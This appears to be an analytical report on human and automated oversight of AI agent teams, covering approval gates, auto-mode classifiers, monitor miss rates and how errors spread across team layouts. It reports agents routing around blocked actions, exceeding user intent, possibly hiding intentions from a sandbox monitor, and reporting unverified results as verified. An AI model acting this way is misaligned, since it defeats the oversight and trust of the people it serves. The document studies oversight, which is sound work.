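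The main objection is that someone who reads the log later can't stop an error that an agent has already acted on. They may find the wrong request limit in Monday's message when they read the log on Friday, but by then the coding agent has written the program and the reviewing agent has approved it.

The reply is that catching an error before agents act on it matters a great deal for some actions and much less for others. If a program with a wrong figure is still a draft, the firm can correct the figure and have the agents write the program again, which may cost less than having a person read every message. If the program is about to go live, or an agent is about to delete a database or pay a supplier, someone should check first. With an approval gate, a person can check the action without reading the earlier messages.

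I think this reply is mostly right, but it has two weak spots.

This argument depends on someone noticing the error while the work is still a draft, and on the work being quick to redo. The agents in AI Village did nothing irreversible, but they wasted many hours on the missing contact list.

The reply also fails when the recipient belongs to another company, because a message can then do harm before any agent acts on it. Once a sales agent has sent a customer's prices to a supplier's agent, nobody can take the message back. Messages that leave the organisation should therefore be checked before delivery, even if the agents inside it talk freely.

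## The case for software in the middle and a person at chosen points

Most of what agents do, such as passing on routine findings, editing drafts and running tests, is easier to undo than sending a customer's prices to a supplier. The intermediate design puts a program between the agents to handle routine messages. The program calls in a person only when something is irreversible or unusual, or needs a judgement the program can't make.

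Such cases may be rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a second agent to review what Codex does. In an illustrative batch of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, an area with restricted access to everything outside it. The reviewing agent checked the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests.

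Someone with three requests to review has time to look into each one. People also seem more willing to object when a question deserves some thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Asking about plans therefore changes the outcome far more often, though this may be because plans give people more to disagree with rather than because people read them more carefully.

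In the exchange-rate example, the program would deliver all three messages by itself. The person would see the request to deploy the finished code, perhaps with an alert that two agents had given different request limits.

### When to call someone

Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, divide the design into four decisions: when a person intervenes (intervention conditions), who that person is (role resolution), what they must do (interaction semantics) and where the request reaches them (communication channel). They propose a separate component that all of an organisation's agents can call, so developers don't have to write the approval rules again for each application.

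Suppose the coding agent proposes to replace the firm's live exchange-rate program. It sends the component a request with the proposed action, the state of the task, its confidence and any constraints. The request also includes a rubric, the criteria for determining whether software can decide or a person must. The component then either returns a decision, such as approve, reject or defer, or passes the request to a person. The agent checks back for the answer or gives an address where the component can deliver it. The answer records whether a person or a program made the decision.

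Cheng and Cheng suggest large financial or operational effects, low confidence, unfamiliar cases and legal requirements as conditions for intervention. The *A2H* protocol has a similar list, under which an agent should contact a person when its confidence in the next step falls below a set threshold, when the step is irreversible, or when the agent is repeating itself without making progress.

Confidence is the weakest of these triggers. A research agent that has misread "hour" as "minute" may be sure of its figure. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of whether agents ask before acting, treats missing permission as a separate reason to ask, which can arise even when the agent knows every relevant fact. For example, an agent may be right that a customer record is a duplicate but have no authority to delete it.

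Triggers are safer when they depend on the action itself and software outside the agent applies them. Cheng and Cheng's design only partly does this. The component applies the rubric, but the agent has to call the component first and may not do so if it detects no problem. The agent can also supply both the rubric and the facts. An organisation would do better to set the rubric centrally, which the design allows.

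### Who answers, and what they see

Cheng and Cheng's component looks up the responsible person when the request arrives. For a payment, this might be a manager in the right reporting line. *A2H* uses a "Human Card", a directory entry with a person's role, expertise, availability and contact details.

The protocol's only case study simulates an agent repairing a faulty checkout service. The agent searches the directory for someone who is available and knows Kubernetes, the software that runs the service, and finds an engineer called Bob. The search doesn't check authority. Bob's card lists him as an approver, but the search could have returned an engineer with no authority to approve the repair.

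*A2H* then distinguishes four kinds of request. A permission request needs a yes or no, a clarification needs a choice between options, a solicitation needs missing information, and a notification needs no answer. Bob first receives a clarification request, because the agent has found two configuration files and can't tell which one is in use. He sees a short summary with a button for each file. When the agent later wants to restart the service, he sees the exact changes and a button to approve them. The simulation shows how the steps work together, but it doesn't measure whether people make better decisions with this system.

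The summary saves Bob time, but the agent supplies its content. If the agent has overlooked a third file, Bob sees only two buttons, with no hint that another choice exists. Cheng and Cheng's component can reduce this problem by fetching facts from the organisation's systems, but it also accepts whatever the agent provides.

The channel affects how quickly a person answers. Cheng and Cheng would send urgent requests by text message or Slack, and the rest by email or to a dashboard.

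### When nobody answers

Neither design sets a deadline or names a substitute. Under *A2H*, an agent that needs permission stops completely until the answer arrives. For less urgent requests, it saves its state, shuts down, and restarts when the reply arrives.

If nobody answers, Claude Code counts that as a refusal and drops the held message. That is the right default for a request to delete a database, and probably for a request to take any other irreversible action. It is less clearly right for other messages, because the dropped message may be a warning that the request limit is wrong, and the coding agent would carry on without it. An unanswered warning should go to a second person.

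### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented version of this design in wide use. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user's rules are checked first and can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. Claude Code then allows most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project's folder. Everything else, including most commands and network requests, goes to a classifier, a second model that decides whether the action may run.

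Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material and reasons about it before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 0.4% when the second stage was added.

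The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions the agent has taken or is trying to take. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because these may contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. For example, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

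When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user had to decide what to do next.

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary permission prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Any action the classifier allows resets the count of consecutive blocks. If no one is available to answer prompts, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working on the rest. Anthropic originally ended such sessions at that point.

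The classifier also checks work that one agent delegates to another. It reads the task before a subagent starts, because inside the subagent the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message and so looks fully authorised. It then checks each of the subagent's actions and reviews them all together at the end. If that final review finds a problem, the orchestrator still receives the results, with a warning attached.

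Anthropic built auto mode to screen actions, and it does much less to screen what agents tell each other. The classifier began reviewing messages only with a version that Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.222 Major Updates* (2026) covered in early August. By default, its rules allow messages between agents working together in the same session. The rules also screen for danger, which doesn't include a wrong figure in a routine message. The classifier never receives the documentation the research agent read, so it couldn't detect that 100 requests a minute was wrong.

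### Who wants this design

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue for this design, and both earn money when agents do more work. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic also makes a safety case, based largely on an experiment in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues complain that frequent approvals often make long unattended sessions impossible. They also report that frustrated users switch the restrictions off altogether, which is a good reason for the design whether or not anyone profits from it.

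Some customers reached the same idea independently. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who had started building a similar tool before auto mode existed. It approved the routine 90% of actions automatically and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. He now uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code, he checks each comment before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has stopped auto mode from approving Slack messages and emails to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a business-software company, goes back to checking each step by hand when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose whom to interview, but even these satisfied users kept a person at the points where a mistake would reach someone else or a live system.

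Security practitioners say much the same. Speakers at the Black Hat conference in August called for human oversight of high-risk actions, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026). ISACA's *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here* describes an emerging model in which an agent needs a person's cryptographic signature before it can transfer money, release code or access sensitive data. Companies that sell identity and access controls would supply the tools for this. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSousa, said at the same conference that having a person in the loop is too slow for many defences against attacks by agents. Google sells such defences, and his point doesn't apply to a team of agents building a program, where a delay gives no attacker an advantage.

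The researchers who propose these designs hope others will adopt them, and the Cheng paper lists a company, Inquiryon, as an affiliation for one of its two authors. But IMDA, which has no comparable product to sell, takes nearly the same position.

### The software's misses become the person's misses

A person who sees only the messages the software sends them can't catch errors in the rest. If the software sends them a share *s* of the serious errors and they catch a share *h* of those, the combined catch rate is *s* × *h*. With *s* at 80% and *h* at 60%, the combined rate is 48%, and even a perfect reader couldn't raise it above 80%. A person who routed every message and caught half of the serious errors would do slightly better. The design therefore depends on people catching a much larger share of errors when they read a few selected messages than when they read everything.

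In auto mode, the classifier blocks most dangerous actions without involving anyone, so any it misses go ahead. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. A person could have settled these cases in seconds if the software had requested confirmation.

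An outside test produced a much worse result. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave auto mode 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* puts the miss rate for dangerous actions at 81%, partly because many risky changes were file edits that never reached the classifier. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since the test in April, so organisations shouldn't expect a rate that high in ordinary use. But the gap between 17% and 81% means an organisation can't assume a published miss rate will hold for its own work.

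OpenAI's reviewer has a similar blind spot because it never sees actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act there unobserved or write a request that looks harmless.

Jason Bloomberg, who advises business leaders and technology vendors, makes a broader objection in SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026). He argues that as automation grows, people end up handling occasional exceptions and miss more problems, and that the systems they supervise often give them too little information to judge. He would have people make every decision that directly affects the business and use agents only to assist. That avoids the problem, but it gives up much of the work that organisations want agents to do.

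Asking people more often would reduce the misses, but users bypass a check that is slow or noisy. For that reason, OpenAI accepted that its code-reviewing agent would miss somewhat more problems in exchange for fewer false alarms.

### Checking the software

One reply is to send the person a random sample of all the traffic, including the edits and sandbox actions that the classifier never sees. If reviewers examine the sample carefully, they can estimate how much the software misses. They can do this after delivery, without slowing the agents down.

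Finding rare errors takes large samples. If one message in 200 contains a serious error, a random sample of 100 has about a 39% chance of including one, and it takes about 600 messages to raise that chance to 95%. Sampling is therefore useful for checking whether the software works, but it will stop few individual errors. No one seems to have tested sampling on messages between agents.

Sampling would also help with a weak point in Cheng and Cheng's suggestion that software might safely take over decisions when people repeatedly approve similar actions. People may have been rubber-stamping those actions, so a small sample that someone has examined carefully is better evidence than a long run of approvals.

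Another reply is to have the software gather evidence itself, without relying on the agent's account. Before Claude runs a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and shows the classifier the result. In the exchange-rate example, the software could fetch the provider's documentation and put the relevant line beside the research agent's figure.

There is some evidence that this helps. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But the classifier can't tell from such information whether the user has agreed to something, which was the problem in most of the real misses Anthropic examined.

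Fixed rules protect more reliably where a miss would do the most harm. A Claude Code user can write a rule that requires Claude Code to ask for approval before particular actions, regardless of what the classifier would decide. Telling Claude in conversation to wait for a review before deploying code is less reliable, because the classifier can lose the instruction when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

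## Does a hub contain errors or spread them?

Passing every message through one hub, whether a human or a program, can make mistakes easier to stop, but it can also spread a mistake to every agent. Researchers have found both effects. In one large comparison, teams with a hub lost less work to errors than teams whose members messaged each other directly. In another set of experiments, a hub-and-spoke team adopted a planted error faster than a mesh did.

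### Five ways to arrange the agents

Kim and Liu ran 260 combinations of model, task and team design. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) are now well behind the best available. The tasks came from six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The five designs were:

- a single agent;
- three independent agents that never communicated, whose outputs the software simply joined together;
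- a hub, in which an orchestrator directed three agents for up to five rounds;
- a mesh, in which three agents read each other's work and debated it for three rounds;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages.

Every design had the same tools and instructions and about the same total reasoning budget, so team members had to share what a single agent could use alone. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

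| Benchmark | Single agent | Hub | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 | Hub, 63.1 |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9 | 62.1 | Mesh, 66.4 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8 | about 32 | Mesh, 34.7 |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | Single agent, 56.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 52.2 | 50.6 | Single agent, 52.2 |
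| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 27.8 | Independent agents, 35.0 |

The hub did best only on financial analysis, where the mesh was close behind at 60.9%. The hybrid never came first, though it was the best of the teams on PlanCraft and SWE-bench Verified. Small gaps on the last two benchmarks mean little, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks there.

PlanCraft shows how a hub can hinder work by dividing it unnecessarily. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

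### What the amplification figures measure

Kim and Liu's figures for error amplification seem to favour the hub much more clearly.

| Design | Error amplification | Overhead | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Hub | 4.4 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 515% | 45.2% |
| Mesh | 7.8 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 58% | 37.0% |

Overhead here is the number of extra reasoning turns a team took compared with a single agent. Kim and Liu report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) for the same performance.

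The figures in the table measure what Kim and Liu call trace-level amplification, which estimates, from the tokens in the agents' traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The 17.2 therefore doesn't mean seventeen times as many errors. Kim and Liu measure that separately, as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and it comes to only about 1.1 to 1.3.

A hub team therefore wasted less effort on errors than a mesh team did, but it didn't finish with fewer wrong answers. On average, the hub failed 53.7% of tasks and the mesh failed 52.3%.

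The relevant comparison for deciding how to route messages is between the hub at 4.4 and the mesh at 7.8, which cost about the same to run. The 17.2 figure doesn't help with that decision because it is for independent agents, which send no messages.

Hub teams had lower rates than meshes for some kinds of error, but not all. Agents contradicted themselves at a rate of 9.1% in hub teams and 11.5% in meshes, and lost track of earlier information at rates of 8.3% and 11.2%. The rate of numerical errors, which include mistakes in converting units, was 18.3% in both. The confusion of minutes with hours in the exchange-rate example is closest to a numerical error, so an orchestrator may be no better than a mesh at stopping it.

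The hub in these experiments was a model, so the results don't show what a human router would catch. The orchestrator also divided up the work and combined the results, which a router doesn't do, and some of the benefit may have come from that. When Kim and Liu tried mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus, a stronger model helped more among the workers than as the orchestrator, which suggests that an able hub can't fully make up for weak agents.

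The other limit is that error amplification did not predict performance once Kim and Liu controlled for other measures of coordination, such as overhead and efficiency (p = 0.658). If amplification made no difference, chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about two times in three.

I don't think this is good evidence that containing errors is useless. The analysis has only one value per design for amplification and for each of the other coordination measures, and five designs are too few to separate the effects of several such measures. High amplification was also associated with worse results on tasks that single agents already did well (p = 0.022), which hints at an effect, although the association didn't survive a correction for the number of associations tested. The study does rule out arguing that a hub gives better results simply because 4.4 is lower than 7.8.

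### When the hub has the error

In one experiment in *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a random codeword in teams of five agents and tracked its spread over five rounds. They ran each layout 20 times and counted an agent as affected once its output contained the exact codeword. In the star (a hub-and-spoke layout), every agent was affected by the end. The codeword spread more slowly in the mesh but still reached 98% of agents. In a one-way chain, where each agent read only the one before, it reached 92%.

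A meaningless codeword can't be true or false, so this experiment measures copying rather than belief. It is a poor guide to how AI agents weigh a doubtful claim, but a fairly good model of a person who forwards messages without reading them.

In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues gave the first agent to act instructions containing an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved. They tested six popular frameworks for building agent teams. In five of them every agent took up the notice, and in the sixth 89% did. Several of the teams included an agent to review the work, but that didn't reliably stop the notice from spreading.

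The most useful result for human routing is that hubs spread their own errors but blocked most errors that came from workers. Xie and colleagues varied where the error started in two hub-and-spoke frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. When it began at the hub, the infection rate was 100% in both. When it began with a worker, the rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

This largely removes the conflict with Kim and Liu. Their orchestrators cross-checked the workers' outputs before combining them, and Xie and colleagues' hubs also stopped errors from spreading in that situation. The star seems dangerous when the hub accepts a mistake, because no one checks what the hub sends to the workers.

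*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives a formula for how the risk of error depends on the hub's checking. Suppose *n* agents each do one part of a job, each part goes wrong with probability *p*, and the hub catches a share *d* of the errors. Each part then has an uncaught error with probability *p*(1 − *d*). The chance of at least one uncaught error in the whole job is at most *np*(1 − *d*), which is *n*(1 − *d*) times the chance that a single agent gets its part wrong. If *d* is zero, this bound is *np*, the same as without a hub.

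In Banu's example, three coding agents each make a mistake 10% of the time. Without a check, the combined work is wrong 27.1% of the time. A reviewer who catches half the mistakes lowers that to 14.3%.

Banu warns against using the formula backwards, dividing 17.2 by 4.4 to conclude that Kim and Liu's orchestrators caught about three quarters of errors, because the figures average over very different tasks and don't measure the quantity in the formula. The formula also assumes that the hub never adds errors, but in Xie and colleagues' worst cases it did.

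### How an error spreads, term by term

Banu's formula covers a single check at the end of a job. When agents exchange messages over several rounds, an error that gets past the hub once can come back from several directions. Xie and colleagues describe this with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics:

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The left side is the probability that agent *i* holds the error in the next round. The right side adds the probability that the agent already held it to the probability that it has just picked it up.

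- *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the error in round *t*.
- δ (delta) is the chance that an agent holding the error drops it during a round, whether because it notices the mistake, checks a source or simply forgets. The first term, (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*), is therefore the probability that the agent held the error and kept it.
- 1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that the agent doesn't hold the error yet and so can still pick it up.
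- *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s messages and 0 if it doesn't. These ones and zeros describe the layout.
- β (beta) is the chance that one exposure to the error makes the reader adopt it.
- The product, written ∏, is the chance that none of the agents that *i* reads passes the error on. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one does.

For the mesh, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 fit the codeword experiment best. With these values, an agent that hears the error from one colleague has a 37% chance of adopting it in that round. If all four colleagues repeat it, the chance rises to 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 84%. The model assumes that each colleague has an independent chance of persuading the agent, even if all four got the error from the same source.

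When very few agents hold the error, the equation simplifies, and each round multiplies the expected spread by roughly 1 − δ + βρ. Here ρ (rho) is the network's spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue, in absolute size, of the grid of ones and zeros. It measures how strongly the layout multiplies whatever travels through it. If every agent reads *k* others, the spectral radius is *k*, so it is 4 for a five-agent mesh. For a five-agent star it is 2, the square root of the number of spokes.

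The multiplier is greater than 1, and the error grows, when

βρ > δ.

In the mesh, βρ is 1.48, about 59 times δ. Agents pick up the error far faster than they drop it.

The fitted β partly reflects the layout, not just how gullible the agents were. It was 0.37 in the mesh, 0.67 in the star and 0.92 in the chain, although the agents were copying the same kind of codeword each time. Perhaps an agent with four messages to read is less likely to repeat any particular one. Whatever the reason, it isn't safe to use the mesh's values to predict how errors would spread in a different layout.

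Another weakness of the threshold is that it indicates only whether an error keeps multiplying, not whether it reaches every agent. A one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero, so by the threshold an error shouldn't grow there at all. The codeword still reached 92% of the agents, passing down the line one step at a time. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

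Adding links doesn't always make matters worse. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, show that the effect depends on how much traffic each link carries as links are added. If every link carries the same amount, more links mean more exposure. If each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its recipients, each link gets weaker as links are added, and in their simplest case the threshold doesn't depend on the number of links.

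They also ran a small test with six copies of the model grok-4.3. When an agent with a false claim had two neighbours, an average of 0.67 of them adopted it, compared with 1.33 of four neighbours and 1.67 of five. The share who adopted the claim was one third each time, so the extra spread came entirely from the larger number of neighbours. The test is mostly a check on the arithmetic, because the researchers told each agent how reliable its own information and its neighbours' reports were, and the agents followed those numbers in all 420 decisions.

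### Where the error enters and how each agent responds

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how false information affects teams of agents on questions that have right answers. Each question required facts from several Wikipedia articles. They tested three of Alibaba's Qwen models in six team designs. In one condition, every agent that read the shared task received the false information, and in the other only one agent did.

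Averaged over the six designs, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared input, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received it. Using a better model gave little protection. The largest of the three models was the most accurate in every design when there was no error, but it still lost 21 to 33 points in each team design when all the agents received the error.

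These results fit well with the gap Xie and colleagues found between errors that start at a hub and errors that start with a worker. A hub that sends the same mistake to everyone turns a local error into a shared one. But Yu and colleagues put the error directly into the task, so they didn't test a hub spreading it.

Layout also mattered. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a shared error cut the mesh's accuracy from 38% to 8%. A design in which agents received feedback and revised their answers started lower, at 34%, but fell only to 28%.

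Yu and colleagues then tried to predict the damage an error would do. They measured how much a false input changed each agent's output, and combined these responses along the paths that messages took through the team. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the observed effects, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a method that predicted the final output directly from the initial error, ignoring the agents in between. An agent that tends to question what it receives therefore protects the agents after it, and two teams with identical layouts can behave quite differently.

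This gives some support to checking at chosen points. In a further experiment, the researchers made some agents unable to do their jobs, which cut accuracy to about 17%. Restoring the one agent their method picked out raised it to 31%, close to the undamaged team's 32%. But a missing contribution is easier to spot than a plausible false one, and all this evidence comes from question answering with one family of models.

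### How much a router would have to catch

The spreading model lets us estimate how good a router would need to be. Xie and colleagues don't make this calculation, and the one below is only an illustration using their fitted values for the five-agent mesh.

Suppose a person stands between the agents, forwards everything to the same recipients as before, and stops a share *c* of the messages that carry the error. Each exposure then gets through only 1 − *c* of the time, so β becomes β(1 − *c*). The error stops growing if

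0.37 × 4 × (1 − *c*) < 0.025,

which requires *c* to be greater than about 98.3%. A router would have to stop more than 98 of every 100 bad messages, and whether people come anywhere near that is a separate question.

However, the threshold is a strict test for a short job. The next table shows the full equation run for five rounds, starting with one mistaken agent.

| Share of bad messages caught | Early growth per round | Agents holding the error after five rounds |
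|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.46 times | 4.8 of 5 |
| 50% | 1.72 times | 4.3 of 5 |
| 90% | 1.12 times | 1.6 of 5 |
| 98.3% | 1.00 times | 1.0 of 5 |

A router who catches half of the bad messages achieves very little, because the agents have so many chances to receive the error again. A router who catches 90% falls short of the threshold but keeps the error to fewer than two agents on average. That may be good enough for a job that ends after five rounds, but it isn't for a team that runs for weeks.

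The answer also depends on which agents the person forwards messages to. If each agent receives the messages of only one other agent, the spectral radius drops from 4 to 1 and the required catch rate falls to about 93%. Sending each message only to the agent that needs it therefore helps contain errors even when the person misses them, though a program could do this just as well.

### What the calculation leaves out

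The model treats every bad message as a fresh test, but a person who has caught an error once is more likely to catch it again. A router who knows that the request limit is 100 an hour will probably stop every message that gives a different figure, while one who hasn't looked it up may pass them all. If a person recognises half of all errors and catches those every time, half of the errors don't spread and the other half spread as though nobody were checking. That is much better than the 50% row in the table suggests, but raising the average catch rate a little wouldn't help with the errors that the person can't recognise.

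The calculation also assumes that the router can only block messages. But a person can go back to the research agent and correct the figure, so that the agent stops sending the wrong one, which raises δ in the model. If the router gets half of the mistaken agents corrected in each round, δ becomes 0.5 and the required catch rate drops from 98% to about 66%.

Warning everyone helps in another way, because an agent that already knows the right figure is less likely to accept the wrong one. Niu and colleagues' version of the model has separate terms for agents that have already verified the claim, agents that reject it on receipt, and how quickly agents that spread it get corrected. These terms multiply, so if a router halves the number of agents open to the error, the chance that each of them adopts it, and the time that the source keeps repeating it, the error's early spread falls to an eighth.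 Niu and colleagues also account for agents losing a correction over time, which is a risk when a long session exceeds a language model's context window.

Speed matters for the same reason. When Xie and colleagues corrected an error at the second step of a job, the team had produced one round of contaminated work on average. When they corrected it at the sixth step, the team had produced almost four. The increase is partly inevitable, because later corrections always have more to undo, but it still favours a router who reads messages before delivery over a person who reads the log afterwards.

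Some of the calculation's assumptions favour the router. It assumes that the person never introduces an error, but a router who changes a correct figure to a wrong one puts the mistake at the hub, where it spreads fastest. It also assumes that agents treat a forwarded error like any other, but they may trust unlabelled text from the router more because it looks like the user's own words. If every error the router missed persuaded its reader, β would be 1 and the required catch rate would rise to 99.4%.

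## Do people catch errors that pass between agents?

No one seems to know what share of the bad messages between agents a person could stop. To find out, researchers could give the same jobs to two groups of agent teams, plant errors in some of the messages, and route all of one group's messages through a person. They would then count the errors the person stopped and any new ones the person added. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Anthropic tested 1,053 people on approving commands, not messages, and most smaller studies ask one person to check one agent's finished work.

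Evidence from similar situations suggests that people catch errors that agents miss. But they seem to do so largely by looking at the results of the work, which a person who only relays messages may never see. When people miss an error, they are often confident that the work is correct.

### Which errors show up in a message

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators classify the handoff errors in 824 logs of agent teams. In 37% of cases, the sender passed on something wrong, such as a false fact or a mistaken unit. In 29%, it left out something the recipient needed, and in 27%, the agents used the same name for different things or different names for the same thing. The other 7% were requests to an agent that wasn't suited to the work.

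A person who knows the job and reads every message has a fair chance of noticing a missing detail, a muddled name or a misdirected request. A false statement, such as the wrong request limit, is harder to catch because nothing in the wording shows that it is wrong.

Lin and colleagues also built AgentAsk, a program that inspects each handoff and sends one of the agents a short question if something looks wrong. It raised accuracy by up to 4.69% on five benchmarks and added less than 10% to time and cost. A human router would have to beat this modest gain to justify the extra delay.

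In many failed runs, the agents already had information that could have revealed the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failures by six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those cases. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A person who read that note would probably have blocked the result.

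In another 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it. A person routing the messages might not have seen it either, since an agent's messages may not include what the agent overlooked.

Errors in the first instructions look easiest for a router to catch. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents who answered never saw the user's real question. Anyone who knew what the user had asked could have caught this by reading one message. Errors in general typically occurred in the first fifth of a run.

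Wang and colleagues judged that human review could have reached the error in 31 of the 95 runs (33%), but never rated it the most direct remedy. They thought an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have reached it in 70 (74%). These are opinions about what might have worked, since nobody reran the jobs with a reviewer in place. Anthropic's Claude annotated the runs, and the researchers don't report that humans checked its annotations.

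### How often agents repair each other's errors

A human router is more useful when agents don't reliably correct one another. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) used a model to find 3,044 local errors, meaning mistakes that didn't decide a run's outcome by themselves, in 1,828 runs by agent teams. The agent that made the error corrected it or worked around it 35% of the time. Orchestrators stepped in for 9.8% of the errors, and other agents repaired only 1.4%. The teams carried another 17.6% forward unrepaired, and most of the rest were trivial, such as duplicated work.

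These figures leave out the errors that caused a run to fail, which a human router would most want to stop. Most of the runs also used older models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers then tested how much correcting an error would have helped. They restored a failed run to the point of a local error, replaced the faulty step with a corrected one, and let the team continue. In four of seven set-ups, the correction rescued 23 to 46 percentage points more of the failed runs than restarting from the same point without it. In the other three, there was no clear benefit.

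### One scientist and a team of agents

The best record of a person working among agents comes from Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026). In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, they audited three X-ray experiments in which one scientist and a team of Claude agents mapped the structure of nanoparticle samples. The scientist set the goals, and a lead agent turned them into tasks for four specialist agents. One ran the instrument, one analysed the data, one chose where to measure next, and one produced reports and live plots.

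The agents could message each other directly, so the scientist was not a router. Each experiment produced 1,362 to 1,881 messages, and the scientist wrote 16 to 19% of them.

Afterwards, the researchers used a model to search the transcripts for corrections, meaning messages that showed that an earlier claim or action was wrong. For each correction, the model traced who introduced the error, who caught it and who fixed it. Two models from another company checked these accounts and confirmed 79% and 84% of them, and a human annotator confirmed 18 of the 21 in a sample.

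| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Scientist caught another's error | 16 (18%) | 13 (8%) | 26 (18%) |
| Lead agent caught another's error | 16 (18%) | 40 (25%) | 32 (22%) |
| Specialist agent caught another's error | 21 (24%) | 68 (42%) | 31 (22%) |
| Whoever made the error caught it | 34 (39%) | 41 (25%) | 54 (38%) |

The scientist did as well as the lead agent in the first experiment and nearly as well in the third, but much worse in the second. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the lead agent's smaller context window in the second experiment may explain this. The software had to condense the lead agent's history 21 times, and the specialists corrected many of its statements about their programs.

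These percentages are shares of the errors that somebody caught. The audit doesn't include errors that nobody noticed, so the percentages don't show whether the scientist caught most of the errors they had a chance to see or only a few.

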